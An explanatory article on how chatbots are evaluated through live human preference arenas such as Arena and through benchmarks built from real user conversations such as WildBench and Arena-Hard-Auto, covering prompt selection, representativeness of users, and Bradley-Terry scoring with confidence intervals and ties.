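# Live human preference arenas and benchmarks built from real user conversations

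## What arenas and benchmarks built from user conversations are

Human preference arenas and benchmarks built from user conversations are two ways to test chatbots that run on large language models (LLMs). Both use requests that have no single correct answer, such as drafting a letter or planning a trip. In an arena, members of the public type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. In a benchmark built from user conversations, researchers take a fixed set of requests from recorded chats, collect every model's answers and have another language model grade them. The best-known arena is the website Arena (arena.ai), which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. WildBench, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere released in 2024, is a prominent benchmark built from user conversations.

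### Why an answer key is not enough

In most tests of language models, researchers write the questions, set the correct answers and count how many a model gets right. MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, is the usual example. It is a static benchmark, meaning that every model gets the same prompts (the text a user sends to a model). Such benchmarks are popular because they are cheap and anyone can repeat them, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

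Exam-style benchmarks can miss differences that matter to users, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) show with a small demonstration in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They asked two models an MMLU question about what happens when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds in the secondary market. LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training in conversation, and Vicuna-13B, a version of it with extra training on chats, both answered correctly that the money supply increases, so an exam would score them equally. The researchers then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B produced three near-copies of a phrase about the money supply, while Vicuna-13B wrote about mortgages, prices and jobs. Most people would call Vicuna-13B a much better assistant.

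Nobody can write an answer key for that follow-up, because many different answers would do. Older metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU roughly measure how closely a model's words match a reference answer, and Zheng and colleagues found them ineffective for open-ended questions. A person or a model therefore has to read the answer and judge it, and that judgment can be wrong. GPT-4, which graded the exchange, called Vicuna's answer accurate, although Vicuna had suggested that the central bank's purchases might push mortgage rates up, when such purchases normally push rates down.

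Static exams also become less reliable once their questions are public, because the questions can end up in a model's training data and the model may then score well from memory. This problem, called contamination, occurs when training data contains test prompts or close copies of them. New exams help, but they are expensive to write. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a cost of more than $120,000 for the 500 expert-written multiple-choice questions in GPQA, a science exam.

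Chiang and colleagues sort benchmarks by whether their prompts are static or arrive live, and by whether success means matching a correct answer or winning someone's preference. Arena uses live prompts and human votes. A log-based benchmark uses static prompts, which its creators select from recorded conversations between real users and chatbots. Instead of an answer key, it uses an LLM judge, a language model instructed to score an answer or choose the better of two. The main dispute about log-based benchmarks is whether the LLM judge's judgments can stand in for human preferences.

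### One battle on Arena

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a real user's request for an essay of more than 1,200 words on what the G20 summit, the meeting of the world's largest economies, does for the global economy, trade and development, and on the role of young people in shaping the future. The user also wanted the essay to be beautiful and poetic, use a rich vocabulary, be full of factual data, and include some ancient Indian history.

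Suppose a visitor types this request into the text box in Arena's battle mode. Arena picks two models and shows their essays side by side, as Model A and Model B. If she cannot decide between them, she can send both models follow-up messages before she votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes four voting buttons on the site in 2023 and 2024: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Arena reveals the models' names only after she votes. One battle consists of one prompt, two anonymous answers and one vote. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the site then draws new models for her next prompt, even if she stays in the same chat.

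Anonymity matters because a visitor who knew that one essay came from a famous company might vote for the company. According to its *FAQ*, Arena excludes from the official rankings any vote that a visitor casts after learning the models' names. Votes from the site's side-by-side mode, where visitors choose the models themselves, do not count either. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mention a model's or a developer's name, because a visitor could otherwise ask each model who made it.

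Arena doesn't pay visitors or tell them how to weigh an essay's poetry against its data, or whether to disqualify an essay of 900 words. Visitors only make a pairwise comparison, a choice between two answers to the same prompt. Chiang and colleagues chose this format because they saw no way to hold a large and changing crowd to one grading standard, and people can say which essay they prefer without deciding what would merit a seven out of ten. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, then converts the choices into one Arena score for each AI model.

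Later evidence supports the choice of pairwise comparisons. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In the fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, so visitors had become harder to please. Yet in 2024 the stronger model of a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that named a winner. A leaderboard of average marks out of ten would therefore probably have been misleading within a year.

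### One task on WildBench

The G20 request comes from WildChat, a public collection of logged chats, not from Arena. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots online, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they were all asked to consent to the collection and release of their conversations. The two services gathered 1,054,528 conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. Zhao and colleagues withheld 14,743 of these from the public release for use in WildBench. Lin and colleagues filtered WildChat's logs for difficulty and variety to produce WildBench's final set of 1,024 tasks.

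To test a model on the G20 task, the evaluator sends it the request, along with any earlier turns of the conversation, and saves the essay it returns. To help the judge assess the responses, WildBench has a checklist of five to ten questions for each task. Lin and colleagues assembled the checklists from drafts by two models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and then reviewed them by hand. For the essay, the checklist covers the word count, the poetic language, the data, the young people and the ancient Indian references. One question is whether the essay has a clear and logical structure, which is a sensible criterion but not one the user requested.

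GPT-4-Turbo is the judge. Its instructions contain the conversation, the new essay and the checklist, and tell it that it may look beyond the checklist. It writes an analysis and lists strengths and weaknesses before giving a score from 1 to 10. A 5 or 6 means a fair answer with faults such as factual errors, and a 9 or 10 means a perfect one. Lin and colleagues treat 5 as borderline acceptable, so they subtract 5 from each score and double the result. An 8 becomes 6, and a 3 becomes −4. The average over all tasks is the model's WB-Score.

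WildBench's second measure, WB-Reward, works more like a battle. The judge compares each tested model's answer with one from the same baseline model and rates the tested model's answer as much better, slightly better, equal, slightly worse or much worse.

The person who asked for the essay takes no part in either measure. On Arena, the person who types the prompt also votes, and knows what the essay is for. The WildChat user talked to one chatbot and gave no rating. The checklist is a reconstruction of what that user wanted, based on the text of the request, so it misses any purpose the user didn't state.

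### From Chatbot Arena to Arena

The two approaches developed together, and in several cases the same people worked on both. LMSYS, a research collective with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023, and the first battle in its public log is dated April 24. After one month the site had about 30,000 votes. Zheng and colleagues presented it in the same paper as MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that they wrote by hand, with GPT-4 grading the answers. They used the human votes partly to check GPT-4's grading.

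AlpacaEval, also from 2023, is a larger automated test with 805 instructions from several existing datasets. Many of the instructions are simple, such as a request for the capital of Australia. The result is a win rate, which AlpacaEval's documentation defines as how often an automatic evaluator prefers the tested model's output to a reference model's.

In 2024 researchers turned to harder prompts from real users. WildBench appeared in March, with a second version in May. In April members of the Arena team released Arena-Hard-Auto, for which Li and colleagues used language models to select 500 demanding prompts from 200,000 Arena prompts. Its prompts come from Arena, and its creators judge it by how well it reproduces Arena's ranking, so a high correlation between the two is less surprising than it would be for an unrelated test.

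Arena separated from LMSYS in stages. In September 2024 it moved to its own site, lmarena.ai. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) described the move as a graduation. By the time Arena became a company in 2025, it was called LMArena. On 28 January 2026 it dropped the "LM", explaining that the platform had outgrown it.

Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. In June 2026 Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the site had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million visitors a month. That is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so most conversations produce no vote. One mode, in which users chat directly with a model they choose, has no voting. The main text leaderboard uses fewer votes than the site's total. On 22 November 2026 Arena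 (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes there across 427 models, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place at 1,527 points. Separate leaderboards cover images, video, web development, search and other uses.

The table sets Arena beside the three automated benchmarks, each with the prompts and judges that its creators first described.

| | Source of prompts | Number of prompts | Who judges | What a model is compared with |
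|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Visitors, who type whatever they like | No fixed set | The visitor who wrote the prompt | Another anonymous model, which Arena picks |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Arena's logs | 500 | LLM judge (GPT-4-Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro) | One baseline model, GPT-4-0314 |
| AlpacaEval | Existing instruction datasets | 805 | LLM judge | One baseline model: text-davinci-003, later GPT-4 Turbo |
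| WildBench | WildChat's logs | 1,024 | LLM judge (GPT-4-Turbo) with a checklist | Three baseline models (WB-Reward) or none (WB-Score) |

The designs have begun to overlap. In 2026 Arena added what it calls AutoEval scores to its leaderboards, explaining that real-world signals take time to collect.

### Four standards for judging the tests

A score is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. An Arena score records which answers visitors preferred on the prompts they brought. Arena heads its text leaderboard with the question of which model is best at everyday chat, and votes are fairly direct evidence on that question. But companies also use such leaderboards to choose models for very different work. Visitors can also prefer an incorrect answer. Someone who knew no economics could easily have voted for Vicuna's answer, despite what it said about mortgage rates. Log-based benchmarks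 need a further justification, because their scores are a language model's judgments and readers take them as a forecast of how people would judge the answers.

Arenas and benchmarks differ in how much money, time and human effort they require. Lin and colleagues estimate that a WB-Score run takes about $5 and ten minutes. Li and colleagues say Arena needs more than 10,000 prompts per model. Volunteers supply those for free, but too slowly for a developer who wants to compare two versions of a model within a few hours.

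A test is repeatable if running it again on the same model gives the same result. A fixed set of prompts helps a good deal, though an LLM judge may still give a different verdict between runs. Nobody can rerun a month of Arena, because the next month's visitors bring different prompts and, if Chen and colleagues are right, stricter standards.

Resistance to gaming is how hard it is to raise a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. Goodhart's law describes the general danger that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. The obvious way to game a static benchmark is through contamination, so WildBench's creators kept its tasks out of the public WildChat release. Arena relies on new prompts instead. In June 2025 the site, then still called LMArena, estimated that around 70% of each month's prompts were fresh and argued that no model could therefore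 prepare for them. Fresh prompts protect against memorised answers, but much less against a developer who learns what voters tend to like, since that knowledge also applies to new prompts.

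## Where the prompts come from and how they are chosen

Neither Arena nor WildChat recruits a sample of the public, so the prompts in each depend on who uses the service and what they want. Arena uses its visitors' prompts directly in battles. Log-based benchmarks keep only a small fraction of the prompts collected, and their contents depend as much on how those prompts are selected as on what users typed.

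### The volunteers and what they get

A visitor to Arena can try many companies' models in one place, including unreleased ones that developers put on the site under codenames. Arena presents this early access as a benefit of taking part. In return, the site may publish conversations in research datasets or share them with model developers, after removing details that could identify anyone. Arena describes its users as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but doesn't say how many belong to each group.

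LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) covered 33,000 conversations in July 2023, when the site had about 53,000 votes from 19,000 IP addresses. By April 2025 the site had released 1.5 million prompts for research (LMArena, 2025), and another 140,000 conversations followed in July. LMArena (2025) found more than 100 languages in its data from that summer, with slightly more than half of the prompts in English. It classed about a third of all prompts as hard. It later added a stricter label, Expert, which applies to 5.5% of prompts (LMArena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2025).

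Almost no Arena prompt appears with more than one pair of models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for the July release. Two models' Arena scores are therefore based on different questions.

WildChat gave its users free access without the usual limits on how many messages they could send. The collection has kept growing since WildBench drew on it. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes the largest public release, WildChat-4.8M, which covers April 2023 to July 2025 and includes newer models such as GPT-4o and o1. Despite the name, the public version has about 3.2 million conversations, because it leaves out those that WildChat's filters flagged as toxic. Benchmarks built from it therefore exclude about a third of the conversations collected.

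### How typical these users are

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) warns that WildChat's users are probably not typical. It hosted the chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models, and says they mainly attracted developers and people connected to the IT sector. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that free access without a login may also have drawn people on lower incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or people who wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content. WildChat didn't collect demographic details, so nobody can say how large these groups were.

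The best check comes from *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), which compared WildChat-4.8M with Microsoft's own records of conversations from about 12,000 randomly sampled Bing Copilot users in 2024. Among light users, those active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot. Programming made up 14.5% in WildChat and 5.1% on Copilot, while travel made up 0.6% and 3.2%. WildChat's users as a whole resembled Copilot's most active users much more than its occasional ones.

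Hicke and Tomlinson also found that, from about September 2024, WildChat-4.8M contains huge spikes of near-identical prompts for tasks such as translation. These probably appeared because people had connected their own software to the free chatbot. WildBench's tasks come from earlier logs and avoid the worst of this, but anyone building a new benchmark from the larger release has to deal with it.

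Copilot isn't a neutral baseline either, since ordinary use seems to depend a good deal on the product. It belongs to a search engine, and in the first ten days of the study 62.4% of its conversations were simple factual lookups. Belshaw's *The occupational classification of a conversation does not necessarily mean the user* quotes an Anthropic study of conversations with Claude, which found the highest use in software engineering, writing and analytical work. That sounds closer to WildChat. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers asked 300 ChatGPT users to request their histories under European data protection law and donate them. These conversations had more turns and lasted longer than WildChat's, and 71% of the participants said they used ChatGPT for learning and education.

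ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to an OpenAI usage study cited in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026). Benchmarks draw on far fewer conversations, but a few million would be enough if they came from a random sample of users. They don't, and collecting more from the same website won't make the sample random.

There is less evidence about Arena's visitors. Potts and Sudhof chose WildChat for their research partly because arenas tend to make the user an evaluator, sometimes an adversarial one, and people in that role behave differently. Someone who visits a site to compare chatbots may well enter a riddle that the last model got wrong instead of asking for help with a letter they need to write. The mix of visitors could also affect the ranking. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, studied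 more than 580,000 prompts and 100,000 battles from Scale Showdown, another arena, and found that people's professions strongly shaped both what they asked and which models they preferred. If more lawyers started using Arena, some models might move up or down the ranking without having changed.

### Telling the collections apart

*WildVis* (2024), which introduced a search tool for chat logs, shows some differences in subject between two collections. WildChat has a large cluster of requests for prompts to use with Midjourney, an image generator, and more creative writing overall. LMSYS-Chat-1M, an older dataset collected from Arena and a demonstration of the Vicuna model, has a cluster of chemistry conversations.

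In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (October 2026), Suh and Chang tested whether the differences go deeper than subject. They took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven collections, deleted giveaways such as redaction tags, and trained a classifier to identify each conversation's collection from the user's messages alone. It was right 53% of the time, against 14% for random guessing. It could also tell LMSYS-Chat-1M from Arena's July 2025 release with 77.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, so Arena's prompts in one period are a poor guide to its prompts in another.

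Topic accounts for less of this than one would expect. When Suh and Chang selected conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M so that the two sets matched in topic, type of task, style of follow-up and length, accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 74.9%. Creators often defend log-based benchmarks by pointing to a realistic mix of task categories, but a benchmark can have the right share of coding and creative writing and still contain an unusual kind of request within each.

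The study doesn't show which collection is closest to ordinary use, or whether the differences come from recruitment, incentives or dates. A recognisable style of prompt doesn't necessarily change which model wins, but one of Suh and Chang's experiments suggests that it can. They trained simulated users, which are only a rough stand-in for people, on each collection and had them bring the same 100 school mathematics problems to two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the simulated user trained on WildChat, the models solved 9.6% and 10.0% of the problems, effectively a draw. With the one trained on ShareGPT, a collection of chats that people chose to share, Qwen solved 24.8% and Llama 14.4%.

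### From a million chats to WildBench's 1,024 tasks

Lin and colleagues started with WildChat's first million conversations and removed requests shorter than 10 tokens (words or parts of words) or longer than 3,000. This filter would remove AlpacaEval's question about the capital of Australia, which has about seven tokens. It would also remove a request to summarise a long report if the user had pasted the whole report into the message.

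They also dropped conversations with more than five turns, reasoning that longer ones tend to wander between topics. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, calculate that 91% of WildChat's conversations have five turns or fewer, so this rule removes only about one in eleven, but those are the ones in which people worked with the chatbot longest.

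Restricting the benchmark to English removes far more. Potts and Sudhof counted 478,498 English transcripts among the 1,039,785 in WildChat's public release, so this rule excludes 54% of the transcripts. WildBench scores therefore don't reflect how well a model handles other languages, such as Russian or Chinese.

Lin and colleagues removed toxic conversations because they wanted to measure capability, not content moderation. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of whether a model refuses the right requests or refuses too many. This is a sizeable gap because the conversations came from anonymous users who, by some accounts, were keen to test the models' limits.

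Two further filters increase variety. Lin and colleagues used software to convert each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then discarded requests whose similarity to another exceeded 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. They chose that threshold by looking at examples. They also kept only the last conversation from each device, so that one enthusiast with hundreds of chats couldn't dominate. Both filters are sensible, but they remove information about how common a request is. If thousands of students ask for much the same essay, that request has little weight in WildBench, even though it matters a great deal to a chatbot company.

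Lin and colleagues then filtered the tasks by difficulty. They had GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus each analyse the knowledge and reasoning a task required and rate it on a five-point scale from very easy to very hard. They excluded a task only if all three models rated it easy or very easy. The filter therefore depends on how models from early 2024 rated difficulty.

Lin and colleagues drew 1,500 tasks at random from the remaining pool. GPT-4-Turbo summarised what each user wanted, and human reviewers used the summaries to remove requests that made no sense, leaving 1,024. The random draw was meant to preserve WildChat's mix of task categories, and Lin and colleagues describe the result as a natural distribution. That description is fair for subjects but not for difficulty, because the previous step had removed the easy requests within every subject.

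### How BenchBuilder selects Arena's prompts

Li and colleagues designed BenchBuilder to select prompts without human reviewers. To make Arena-Hard-Auto, they started with 200,000 prompts from Arena and removed duplicates, non-English prompts and conversations with more than one turn. Software then grouped the remaining prompts into 4,000 topics.

GPT-4-Turbo read each prompt and checked it for seven qualities:

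- specificity, meaning that the prompt asks for a well-defined output
- domain knowledge
- complexity
- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- real-world application

A prompt's quality score is the number of these qualities it has. Li and colleagues discarded prompts that scored below 6 and topics whose average was below 5. More than 500 topics remained. They picked 250 at random and took two prompts from each, for a total of 500 prompts. Scoring all 200,000 prompts cost about $500.

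With a threshold of 6, a prompt can lack only one of the seven qualities. A request for a wedding poem may be specific, creative and useful in real life, but it would probably fail because it needs little technical accuracy or problem-solving. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored high, while flirty texting strategies scored low. Taking two prompts from each topic also means that the selection doesn't reflect how often Arena's visitors ask about it.

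Li and colleagues compared GPT-4-Turbo's labels on 200 prompts with the majority label from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found 85.6% agreement. This shows that language models interpret the seven qualities in broadly the same way, but not that the people who wrote the rejected prompts would consider those prompts low in quality.

The better defence of the method is that it separates models, which is its purpose. In the three pairs of models that Li and colleagues examined, the gap between the stronger and the weaker model widened as the quality score rose. They also ran BenchBuilder on 150,000 WildChat requests to produce a 250-prompt benchmark, Wild-Hard-Auto, and compared it with 250 WildChat prompts chosen at random. The selected prompts gave scores with non-overlapping confidence intervals for 86.7% of model pairs, compared with 75.6% for the random prompts. The correlation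 with Arena's ranking was 91.5% for the selected prompts and 45.5% for the random ones.

Prompts that are less like everyday use reproduce a ranking based on everyone's votes more closely. The likely explanation is that most models handle an easy request about equally well, so an automated judge's choice between their answers is mostly noise. A benchmark with 250 prompts can't average out that noise the way Arena can over thousands of votes.

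### Three mixes of tasks

The table compares the three resulting benchmarks, using figures from Lin and colleagues. They built one of the benchmarks, but the differences are too large to depend on how anyone defines the categories.

| | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard-Auto | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of the request | 165 characters | 406 characters | 979 characters |
| Turns in each conversation | 1 | 1 | Up to 5 |
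| Main types of task | Over half information seeking; 6% coding, 3% mathematics | Over 57% coding and debugging | More evenly spread over 12 categories |

Lin and colleagues criticise Arena-Hard-Auto for its concentration on code, and Hicke and Tomlinson's figures support them. Programming's share of Arena-Hard-Auto is roughly four times its share of light users' conversations in WildChat and eleven times its share on Copilot. These ratios are approximate because the two teams defined their categories differently. Someone choosing a coding assistant might still prefer Arena-Hard-Auto for its emphasis on code.

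AlpacaEval looks better on the same figures than its critics suggest. Its instructions don't come from chat logs, but its mix of mostly information seeking and little coding looks more like what Copilot's light users do than WildBench's mix does. Taking prompts from real users makes a benchmark realistic in its details, such as the rambling demands of the G20 essay, but doesn't guarantee a realistic mix of tasks.

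### Earlier turns from another chatbot

When a WildBench task has several turns, the tested model continues a conversation that another model began. Suh and colleagues explain that a conversation with n user messages includes the original chatbot's first n−1 replies, and the tested model writes only the next one. In one task, a user wanted a spreadsheet formula to find the last matching value in a column. WildChat's chatbot supplied one, and the user replied that it didn't work. When the chatbot tried again, the user complained that the formula was exactly the same and asked for an alternative, which the tested model must now answer.

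A better model might have given a working formula at the start, leaving the user nothing to complain about. The task measures how well a model recovers from another model's mistake, which is a useful skill but not the same as holding a good conversation. Most of WildBench avoids this problem, since *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 70% of its tasks have a single turn. WildChat is similar, with 63% single-turn conversations in Potts and Sudhof's sample.

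On Arena, a visitor who sends a follow-up before voting is responding to the two models being tested. Since May 2025, visitors have also been able to continue a conversation after voting, which is closer to WildBench's arrangement. The next two models both receive the winning answer as part of the conversation so far. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model receives the answer from its own side of the screen. Around 30% of votes come from these later rounds.

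LMArena found that the inherited answers affect scores. Including the later rounds lowered the scores of all Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell much less in the second round when the answer it inherited had also come from a Gemini model. OpenAI's models showed no consistent pattern. People who stay for a second round may ask different things from those who leave, so the inherited text is not the only possible cause of these changes. But WildBench's multi-turn tasks all contain replies from OpenAI's models, and the tested models probably don't all handle those replies equally well.

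### Newer benchmarks built on user behaviour

Later benchmarks use real requests to test narrower skills. WildIFEval tests whether a model satisfies every constraint in a user request that contains several. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced WildToolBench, which tests tool use, where a model has to call other software to complete a task. It imitates three habits of real users: they ask for things that need several tools in combination, they rely on earlier messages to convey part of their meaning, and they switch without warning between tasks, clarifications and small talk. None of the 57 models tested exceeded 15% accuracy.

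Language models drafted WildBench's checklists from the user's request alone. ExpectBench, from Li, Wang and colleagues, addresses this weakness by using what WildChat's users said next. If someone asks for a travel plan and then writes that it should have been cheaper, a low price becomes one of the expectations for grading new answers to the original request. The benchmark has 12,000 conversations in nine languages, with an average of 2.91 expectations each. Half of the conversations are for testing. GPT-4o scored highest of the six models in the original study, with 2.72 out of 5.

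Low scores are partly a result of this design, because every expectation is something the first chatbot failed to provide, and no model could guess some of them from the opening request. The method also depends on users saying what was wrong, and most don't. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 WildChat conversations, and it found some kind of failure in 63%. In 79% of those cases, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong, often because they had left.

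## How votes become a ranking

Each vote on Arena compares two models. To turn millions of these votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things that people compare two at a time. Win rates would be simpler, but they would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena also has to rank many pairs of models that never met because one left the site before the other arrived.

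### From odds to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives every chatbot a strength, and a chatbot's chance of winning a battle is its share of the two strengths added together. If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 2, A should win three battles in five. The odds on A are then 3 to 2, which is the ratio of the strengths. Taking logarithms turns that ratio into a subtraction. If s is the logarithm of a model's strength, the log-odds that model i beats model j are the difference between their scores:

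log [ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ] = s_i − s_j

It follows that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_j − s_i))

Giving each model a single score is a strong assumption. If A's odds against B and B's odds against C are both 3 to 2, then A's odds against C must be 9 to 4, a 69% chance of winning, whether or not voters have ever compared A and C directly.

The scores come from logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome. Each battle is one row of data, with a column for every model that holds 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for the rest. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. The regression finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With those scores, the number of wins predicted for each model over all its battles equals the number it won. A model that won half its battles against strong opponents therefore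 ranks above one that won half against weak opponents.

Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so Arena can stretch and shift the scale as it likes. It uses the scale of Elo ratings in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. With R for a score on this scale,

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

One unit of s is about 174 points. A 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning, and a 200-point lead gives 76%.

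People often call the results Elo scores, but a true Elo rating changes after every game, so recent games count for more. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that Arena's method gives votes the same weight no matter when visitors cast them. Equal weighting suits a fixed version of a chatbot, which doesn't improve with practice as a chess player does.

### What a ten-point lead means

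Suppose one model leads another by 10 points. The exponent in the formula is −10/400, or −0.025, and 10 to that power is 0.944. The leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 0.944), or 51.4%. In 1,000 battles with a winner, it would win about 514.

A 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of decisive votes, those that name a winner. That difference is too small to notice in ordinary use, and it takes many votes to detect. If two models were exactly equal, one model's share of n decisive votes would fall within 0.98/√n of a half 95% of the time. That margin shrinks to 1.4 percentage points at about 4,600 head-to-head votes, so an evaluator would need about that many to distinguish a 10-point lead from no lead. Even then, the evaluator would miss a real 10-point lead about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 9,500 votes. Halving the lead quadruples both figures.

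To compare two models, Arena uses their battles with every other opponent as well as the votes between them. This helps a great deal if the assumption of one score per model is right.

### Unequal sampling and other corrections

Arena draws some pairs of models more often than others. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and new or leading models can appear more often. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard, but some have more than 100,000.

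Arena reweights the votes in the regression to keep unequal sampling from affecting the scores. The usual method divides each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair, so a vote on a rarely drawn pair counts for more. If Bradley-Terry described the votes perfectly, unequal sampling would make some scores less precise but wouldn't bias them. Bradley-Terry describes the votes imperfectly, so the fitted scores are a compromise between many pairs, and without reweighting the most frequently drawn pairs would dominate it.

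The regression also has columns for influences other than the models. Style control, for example, adjusts for answer length and formatting. According to its changelog, LMArena added two more columns in May 2026, when its leaderboards began to count battles that the site had inserted into one in ten direct-chat sessions. In those battles, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. The regression estimates both effects so that they don't count towards any model's score.

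### From intervals to ranks

Each Arena score has a 95% confidence interval. The site used to calculate these intervals with the bootstrap, which means drawing many random samples from the recorded votes, fitting scores to each sample and measuring how much the scores vary. It later switched to a much faster formula.

In an example from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gets a score of 1124.07 with a variance of 10.85, based on votes that LMArena released in July 2025. The square root of the variance is 3.29, and 1.96 times that is 6.46, so the interval runs from 1117.61 to 1130.53. On the site's own leaderboard, where the model has 124,742 votes, the margin is only 2 points.

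LMArena (2025) introduced its current ranking method on 14 November 2025. The raw rank is a model's place in the order of scores, with no ties. Beside it, Arena shows a rank spread, the range of places the model could plausibly hold:

- The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

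The table shows the top of Arena's text leaderboard shortly before 18 November 2026. The last column applies the Elo formula to the gap between each model's rating and the leader's.

| Model | Arena score | Votes | Rank spread | Leader's expected share against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 | 50.6% |
| Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 | 52.2% |
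| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 | 52.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 | 53.3% |

Carbon's interval runs from 1516 to 1536. No other model's lower limit is above 1536, so Carbon's best possible rank is 1. Two models, Argon and Muse Wonder, have upper limits above 1516, so its worst possible rank is 3. Carbon's 4-point lead over Argon is well within the margins of error, and distinguishing a lead that small from an even split would take about 29,000 decisive votes between the two. By 22 November the lead on Arena had grown to 7 points, still too small to establish that Carbon is ahead.

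The differences remain modest far down the list. Carbon, in first place, is expected to win 54% of its battles against the model in tenth place and only 62% against the one in hundredth place, which had 1439 points.

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can happen even when their scores differ by more than the margin of error. Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 count as tied because both spreads include rank 3, although their score intervals don't overlap. Carbon and Muse Wonder also count as tied. Their intervals overlap by one point, but their scores differ by 15 points, and the margin of error on that difference is only about 12 points if the two errors are independent. The difference between two models' scores, with its margin of error, is a better basis for comparing them than their ranks.

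The intervals cover only the random variation in which votes a model received. They don't cover errors in the method's assumptions: that a tie is evidence that two models are equally good, that one score describes a model against every opponent, and that votes are independent, with fixed odds for each pair of models.

### Ties

The basic Bradley-Terry model doesn't account for ties, which are common in Arena. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ties made up 30–40% of the battles in each of three public datasets. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, which treats it as evidence that the two are equally good and pulls their scores closer together.

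Arena also offers a version of the text leaderboard that leaves out ties. Excluding them increases Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Llama 3 70B, Meta's 2024 model, from 249 points to 356, but hardly changes the order of the models. The top eight are in the same places on both lists, and Llama 3 70B is 310th on both.

Counting ties as half wins also changes what a 10-point lead means. On the default leaderboard, 51.4% is the leader's share of wins plus half its share of ties. If 30% of battles end in a tie, the leader wins about 52.1% of the rest, and about 2,300 decisive votes would be enough to distinguish that rate from 50%. The 4,600 figure applies to scores calculated from decisive votes alone.

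Tang and colleagues doubted that a tie means two models are equally good. They replayed the battles in order, predicting each result before updating the ratings. They did this with four rating systems, including Elo and a version of Bradley-Terry. On average, the predictions were 0.5% to 3% more accurate, in relative terms, when ties didn't change the ratings, even though the systems still had to predict which battles would be tied. Leaving out the same number of battles at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come just from using less data. For Bradley-Terry on battles between search tools, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 47.3%.

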